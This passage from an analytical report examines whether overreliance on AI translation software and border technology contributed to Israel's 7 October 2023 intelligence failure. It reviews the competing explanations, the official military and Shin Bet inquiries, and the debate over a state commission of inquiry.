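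### The policy of containing Hamas

One political explanation is that the government had reasons to want the conception to be true. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) argues that the intelligence agencies deferred to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's policy of containing Hamas. Netanyahu let Hamas govern Gaza and allowed money from Qatar into the territory. This kept the Palestinians divided between Hamas and the Palestinian Authority in the West Bank, which helped prevent a Palestinian state. Netanyahu denies having had such a strategy. The prime minister's office also decides what it needs to know from the agencies, and Jones and Pinfold argue that questions based on the assumption that containment is working shape the answers before the analysis begins.

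Stein argues more narrowly that politicians are supposed to challenge beliefs like the officers' view that Hamas was deterred, and that the coalition formed in December 2022 had no reason to. She does not claim that politicians caused the belief. The coalition's far-right members cared most about settlements in the West Bank, and a quiet Gaza let the government concentrate on them. Troop deployments reflected this priority. Stein counts 21 or 22 battalions in the West Bank on the day of the attack, while Jones and Pinfold count 32 there and only two around Gaza.

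Kuperwasser rejects the idea that intelligence officers wrote their assessments to please the government. In March and July 2023, Saar warned Netanyahu in writing that the conflict over the government's judicial reforms was encouraging Israel's enemies to attack. The head of Shin Bet warned in July that war was coming. Netanyahu called such warnings exaggerated. But according to Kuperwasser, the military's letters did not identify Gaza as a possible source of attack. The intelligence chiefs were willing to give Netanyahu unwelcome warnings, so they probably did not warn him about Gaza because they did not expect an attack from there.

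The 2022 coalition can also explain only part of the failure, because officers had dismissed Jericho Wall months before that government took office. The longer history in Jones and Pinfold fits the timing better, because the Qatari payments began in 2018. Even then, the government and the intelligence community influenced each other. Stein writes that Netanyahu allowed the payments in response to a proposal from the intelligence community.

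### The analyst who read the plan correctly

These explanations share a strong argument against blaming technology. Unit 8200 obtained the Jericho Wall plan, and V. recognised that Hamas was rehearsing it, but other people overruled her. If software had caused the failure, one would expect the unit to have missed or misunderstood the plan. Hanauer and Connell conclude that Israel's leaders were unwilling to see "the connections that analysts made for them". The colonel who called V.'s scenario imaginary served in the Gaza Division, outside Sariel's unit, so Sariel's reforms do not readily explain his judgement.

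The argument applies only to information that Israel had collected, and Kuperwasser sees large gaps in that information, especially about decisions by Hamas's leaders. Thousands of Hamas fighters prepared for the attack, but none reported it to Israel, and Israel was not monitoring any of them in a way that revealed it. Hanauer and Connell trace part of the problem to a 2021 decision to assign fewer people to Gaza so that Unit 8200 could concentrate on Iran and other targets, a choice that a unit with no AI could also have made.

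### The surprise of October 1973

Israel had suffered a similar surprise in October 1973, when its military intelligence had no AI. A year earlier, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had told his military council that he would go to war with the weapons he had, which contradicted the Israeli belief that Egypt would wait for better ones. Days before the attack, a junior intelligence officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two reports arguing that Egyptian exercises along the Suez Canal were a cover for an assault. His superiors ignored him, much as V.'s superiors later rejected her conclusion.

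The comparison shows that an intelligence service can make this kind of mistake without AI, but technology may still have contributed in 2023, since different causes can lead to the same mistake. Technology was also involved in 1973. Military intelligence had secret listening equipment, called the "special means", that could overhear senior officials in Cairo. Prime Minister Golda Meir later testified that knowing about it had made her confident there would be a warning. But the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had ordered the equipment turned off after a brief test on 4 October. When ministers asked what it had picked up, he told them the lines were "absolutely quiet".

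Stein blames the 1973 failure on Zeira's deception and does not count it as a case of overconfidence in technology. But the deception worked because ministers trusted the equipment. In 2023 officers were again reassured by the lack of a signal while an important system was down, this time apparently without knowing it was down. The 1973 case therefore weakens the argument for blaming AI more than the argument for blaming trust in technical warning.

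### The critics' reply

Critics of the unit's technical culture can accept that people overruled V. and still ask why she had so few allies. They can argue that officers who knew Hamas well might have been more willing to support her. Kuperwasser, who considers the conception the main cause, gives this argument some support. He writes that fewer researchers had a thorough command of Arabic or academic knowledge of Islam, and that the claims of excessive reliance on technology are broadly true. But he attributes the loss of expertise partly to factors unrelated to software, namely the army's career structure and short postings in research jobs.

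He also takes seriously the suspicion that the search for targets weakened early warning. The army, he writes, gave most of its best intelligence people and much of the money to supporting operations. In 2015 Halevi, then head of military intelligence, said that its wartime role had shifted from giving classic warning to supporting troops in combat. Strategic warning had been the main subject of the course for intelligence officers about a decade before Kuperwasser wrote, but the army later neglected it. Jones and Pinfold conclude that the focus on targets came at the expense of early warning.

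This is the most plausible form of the criticism of technology-centred intelligence, and the problem it describes began well before Sariel took command. It is still unclear how much having more experts would have helped. If Michael Milshtein is right that language skills declined over the half-century after 1973, the officers serving that year were surprised despite having the skills their successors lacked.

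### Good tools used badly

Some commentators take the middle position that the technology was sound but people misused it. Jacob Rimer, a former Israeli security official who works as an AI and security consultant, argues in Ynet's *October 7 failure* that automatic translation can help gather signals intelligence but cannot be its "main pillar". He thinks every soldier who works on Arab adversaries needs to understand their language and culture, and he wants senior commanders to have more technical training.

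*The October 7 Hamas attack* (Carchidi, 2023) distinguishes between a machine that fails at its task and people who expect too much of it. An AI system may fail, for instance, when it receives data unlike its training data. Carchidi sees no sign that the border sensors or Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system, failed in this way. Hamas destroyed equipment the sensors depended on and fired more rockets than Iron Dome could handle, and the mistake was to have no adequate backup.

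The distinction works well for the barrier but less well for Unit 8200. Former officers said that the unit's Arabic-language software missed important slang, and a technical system broke down hours before the attack. Those were faults in the tools as well as in their use. The middle position also overlaps with that of the critics, who also blame commanders for relying too much on machines.

Carchidi leaves open whether commanders removed soldiers from the Gaza border because they trusted the technology there, or whether they wanted the soldiers in the West Bank and trusted the technology because it allowed the move.

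## What the official inquiries found about technology

Four official inquiries have examined the failure. The IDF and Shin Bet each investigated themselves, and the IDF's chief of staff chose the retired generals who led the other two. None of these investigators has publicly blamed an AI system for the surprise. But the army has admitted relying too much on the border barrier, and the general investigating Jericho Wall has criticised colleagues who thought software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners.

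### The army's investigations of itself

On 27 February 2025 the IDF released a 19-page report, its first official account of its mistakes, according to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*. Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, had insisted on starting the investigations early in the war, although some commanders feared recriminations while soldiers were still fighting. Al-Monitor (2025) reports 77 separate investigations into particular communities, bases and battles. Ynet reports 18 at the level of the General Staff, the army's high command.

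The investigators were tasked with drawing operational lessons and leaving the government's decisions aside, but they still criticised the state's policy of "conflict management", which aimed to keep Gaza quiet without resolving the conflict. According to JNS, they concentrated on how the army's view of Gaza had developed since 2018, the decisions made on the eve of the attack, and the first days of fighting. Technology was not a main topic, so the army's statements about it come from findings on other subjects.

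The investigators largely agreed with those who blame the conception for the failure. They called the surprise "a classic intelligence failure" and compared it with Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the war of October 1973. Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports that they criticised the Research Division's methods and an organisational culture that produced bias and a false sense of superiority. They also concluded that the Military Intelligence Directorate had not helped decision-makers see that their approach to Hamas was wrong.

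Two of the army's statements bear on the argument about technology. The first, quoted in Dawn (2025), is that Israel had relied too heavily "on intelligence, barriers, and defensive measures alone". This supports the charge that commanders trusted the barrier too much. It gives less support to criticism of Unit 8200's software, because "intelligence" covers agents and human analysts as well as intercepted calls. The word "alone" suggests that the army was objecting to the lack of other measures, such as more soldiers on the border or earlier action against Hamas.

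Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) quotes the second statement, which describes "a decline in deep familiarity with the enemy's different worldview". This comes close to the critics' charge that Israel lost people who understood Hamas. The statement does not attribute the decline to automation, however. Short postings or sending the best people to other work could also have caused it.

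Later summaries used stronger language. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists "overreliance on technological surveillance" among the army's findings, which is narrower and more pointed than the army's own wording about barriers and intelligence. DW's report on the inquiry includes the claim that Israel's leaders "became addicted" to intelligence produced by advanced technology, but this is the opinion of Yossi Yehoshua, a journalist at the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, and not a finding of the investigators.

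The army's investigations also have an obvious weakness in that its branches examined their own conduct. The Intelligence Directorate found no negligence or dereliction of duty by any of its personnel. The Ynet opinion article *Examining the failures of Israel’s intelligence on October 7* argues that these investigations fell short and that the directorate had not changed its mindset. If the directorate wanted to protect its technology projects, it would have had a reason to play down their faults, but it would also have had a reason to blame software if that spared its officers.

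### Shin Bet's inquiry

Shin Bet published a summary of its own inquiry in early March 2025. Ronen Bar, who was head of the agency both then and on the day of the attack, accepted that it had failed to prevent the massacre. He wrote that he would carry "this heavy burden" for the rest of his life.

According to the summary, Shin Bet knew the night before the attack that Hamas had activated Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, one of five signs that intelligence officers noticed that night. Its agents dismissed this warning because Hamas had activated a similar number of cards at the same time the previous year, Michigan Public reported. At 4:30 a.m., two hours before the attack, Bar briefed his deputies about the worrying signs. Shin Bet sent a team south, but it was too small to stop the attack.

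The comparison with 2022 may have misled the agents. The Jerusalem Post has since reported that Hamas came close to invading in October 2022. If so, the 2022 activation, which made the agents think the 2023 one was normal, could have been preparation for an attack that Hamas postponed. Software trained on earlier activations could have made the same mistake, because someone would have had to label the 2022 activation as harmless or dangerous, and in 2023 nobody in Israeli intelligence knew which it was.

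### The Turgeman panel

Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, who succeeded Halevi in March 2025, asked a panel of retired officers to review the army's investigations. Sami Turgeman, a retired major general who had headed Southern Command, chaired the panel. It was more independent than officers investigating their own branches, but its members were still army veterans reporting to the army's commander. Zamir had also headed Southern Command, from 2015 to 2018, when Hamas was drafting the first versions of its invasion plan.

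The panel found some of the army's investigations inadequate, and the handling of Jericho Wall needed further inquiry. Turgeman and Zamir presented the findings to the defence minister on 9 November 2025, and the IDF released the main findings the next day. Israel Today reports that the panel identified six primary causes, beginning with severe failures in the army's "perception of reality" about Gaza and Hamas.

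According to Israel National News, the panel concluded that IDF units had gathered high-quality information that could have prompted an alert and a significant military response if officers had analysed it professionally. This is the most important finding for the argument about technology because it places the failure after collection, as do those who blame the conception. Critics of automation can accept this finding too. Analysis may be unprofessional because experienced people have left, because those who remain are sure they already know the answer, or both.

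The panel also found mistakes that better translation would not have corrected. It counted poor decisions and poor deployment of forces on the night before the attack as a separate cause. Outside intelligence, it criticised the General Staff for underestimating Hamas and the Operations Directorate for not preparing for a surprise war. Senior officers had warned in 2023 that processes within Israel were undermining its deterrence, but the army did not change its readiness or deployment.

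Two weeks after receiving the report, Zamir dismissed several former commanders from reserve duty, including the former heads of military intelligence (Aharon Haliva), Southern Command (Yaron Finkelman) and Unit 8200 (Yossi Sariel). All three had already resigned. Sariel's dismissal is weak evidence against his technology projects, because Zamir also dismissed officers who had nothing to do with them.

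Some thought the review had not gone far enough. Lappin's *‘Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness’* cites former officers who warned that deeper problems remained. In a September 2026 column in the newspaper Maariv, Alex Nahumson complained that the chief of staff and the General Staff had never undergone a personal, independent investigation like those of the Gaza Division and Southern Command.

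### Roni Numa and speech-to-text

Zamir appointed Roni Numa, another retired major general, to find out why the army had mishandled Jericho Wall. Numa first spoke publicly about the work in July 2026, at a book launch at the Palmach Museum in Tel Aviv, where the broadcaster Kan recorded him. His remarks are the clearest support any official investigator has given for the charge that software replaced people in military intelligence.

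Numa said he was shocked to find "very serious people" in the units who believed that a speech-to-text device could replace signallers, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). The Hebrew word in Arutz Sheva's original report means radio operators, and Numa evidently meant soldiers who listen to the enemy. He contrasted the device with an Arabist, an expert in Arabic language and culture who can interpret what he hears.

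Numa made these comments publicly while his investigation was still under way, and they did not come from a published report. They carry weight because he was investigating with the chief of staff's authority and described a belief he had found among serving personnel. Former officers had made similar complaints to The Washington Post, mostly anonymously.

Numa's remarks lack the detail of a finding. He did not name the units, say how many listeners they had lost, or identify a conversation that the software had misunderstood. He described what people thought they could do rather than what they had done. He also did not say that speech-to-text explained the army's handling of Jericho Wall, which was a written document.

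He described the main problem more broadly, saying that the army had failed for nearly a decade to understand plans "placed at our doorstep" and had not realised that it did not understand Hamas. That period began well before Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in 2021. Numa was also examining how the army makes decisions, and hoped the army would recover some of the initiative and creativity of the Palmach, the elite Jewish force that fought before and during Israel's founding.

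Numa's team appears not to have issued a report by early December 2026. In September, i24NEWS's *How Sinwar's secret message before October 7 was misread by Israeli intelligence* (2026) described a message from Sinwar that Israel had obtained before the attack. Intelligence officials thought it concerned Elizabeth Tsurkov, an Israeli-Russian researcher whom militants had kidnapped in Iraq. This is a press report rather than an inquiry's finding, but if it is accurate, it is another case in which Israel had the information and people misinterpreted it.

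### How far the findings settle the argument

Israel had collected enough information to justify an alert. This is the inquiries' firmest finding, because the Turgeman panel stated it directly and Sariel, who had reason to defend Unit 8200's collection, agreed that his unit had reported on the attack plan in detail. But Sariel admitted that the unit had not learned the hour of the attack, and an alert without a date might have led only to a few days of extra patrols.

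The inquiries have not established whether automation removed people who would have read the information correctly. The army's finding about declining familiarity with Hamas, Numa's remarks and the former officers' testimony all make it plausible that the loss of expertise did some harm. None of them shows how much harm it did, or how much of the loss was due to software. Two kinds of evidence would help:

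- **Staffing records** could show how many Arabic specialists worked on Gaza each year, when they left and what replaced them. The Washington Post's figure for the share of engineers in Unit 8200 cannot show this.
- **Stored recordings** from 2022 and 2023 could show what the software missed. Experienced listeners could go through a sample of the calls that nobody heard at the time and compare their understanding with the transcripts.

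Even clear results from both would not show whether commanders would have listened to the missing experts. Commanders had rejected the conclusion of V., the Unit 8200 analyst who recognised Hamas's rehearsal.

There is no public evidence that an AI system wrongly signalled calm. In the IDF and Shin Bet accounts of the night, people noticed the signs and explained them away, and they found the quiet on the border reassuring without any program having interpreted it for them. One of Unit 8200's technical systems broke down that night, but this was an equipment failure, not a misjudgment of Hamas's intentions by software. This conclusion could change, because the army has published only summaries and the systems themselves are secret.

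Trust in the barrier reduced the forces on the border, according to Ynet's account of the investigations. The army's admission that it relied too much on barriers supports this, and is credible because it is embarrassing. But the inquiries also found that the army was concentrating on other fronts, particularly Hezbollah in Lebanon, and did not see an urgent threat from Gaza. They do not show how many soldiers would have stayed if the barrier had never existed, and commanders who expected a raid by 70 men might have kept only a few more.

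### What the army changed afterwards

The army has since moved intelligence staff closer to field units, which most directly addresses the organisational explanation for the failure. An analyst who works beside the people defending a stretch of border can tell them about a worrying exercise without sending the report through several headquarters, and can hear what the camera observers have seen. The change would help less against a shared false belief, because an analyst and a commander who work together can still both be sure that Hamas is deterred.

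The Intelligence Directorate also turned back to languages and culture. In 2025 the Israeli press reported that it would expand the teaching of Arabic and Islam to its soldiers, and Unit 8200 had already recruited more Arabic speakers. These steps suggest that the directorate's leaders thought it had too little of this knowledge. They do not prove that the shortage caused the surprise, because an organisation tends to repair every fault it finds after a disaster, including those that did not contribute to it.

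The army used AI more widely during the war, especially to find targets, and Unit 8200 trained a tool similar to ChatGPT on intercepted Arabic. The army's commanders evidently did not blame AI for the failure, or at least did not see the failure as a reason to stop using it. They may have been right, but the wider use of AI is not independent evidence of that, because the long war created a demand for targets that software could meet quickly.

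In October 2026, three years after the attack, the news site Walla described the directorate's continuing efforts to rebuild and to prevent another conception from taking hold.

### The missing independent inquiry

Israel has never set up a state commission of inquiry into the attack. Such a commission is the most authoritative and independent kind of investigation under Israeli law. The president of the Supreme Court appoints its members, and it can summon witnesses and make recommendations about individuals. It could therefore demand Unit 8200's staffing records and internal audits, and question the prime minister as well as the generals.

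Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu opposed a state commission of inquiry for three years. At first he said an inquiry should wait until the war was over. He also argued that a state commission would be biased, and objected to giving the judiciary a role while his government was in conflict with it over the courts. His critics reply that politicians should not choose the people who will investigate them.

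Netanyahu's coalition proposed an alternative commission with six members. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, would first try to appoint all six with the support of 80 of its 120 members, according to The Yeshiva World's *OCTOBER 7 COMMISSION BILL CLEARS FIRST READING*. If that failed, the coalition and the opposition would each choose three. The bill passed its first reading on 6 July 2026, while the opposition boycotted the vote and Netanyahu stayed away (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*). The coalition held the vote so that the next Knesset could continue work on the bill from that stage (Ettinger, 2026, *Nearly three years after October 7, inquiry delayed*).

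The election of 27 October 2026 shifted the balance in favour of a state commission. The bloc led by Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of staff, had campaigned on a promise to set one up, and on 25 November the Knesset passed its bill in a preliminary reading by 65 votes to 50. Miri Regev, a minister from Netanyahu's Likud party, accused the bill's supporters of wanting to investigate "our brave and heroic soldiers" instead of finding the truth, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). The October Council, which represents many of the victims and bereaved families, welcomed the vote.

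The bill provides for a five-member commission with a budget of seven million shekels, which would have to issue an interim report within a year of being established. It would examine events from 26 August 2014 to 26 January 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7*. That period includes the construction of the barrier, Sariel's entire command of Unit 8200 and most of the time in which the unit used translation software. It also includes Eisenkot's own term as chief of staff, from 2015 to 2019.

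The bill must pass three more readings to become law. No further vote appears to have taken place by early December 2026, when Eisenkot was still trying to form a government.
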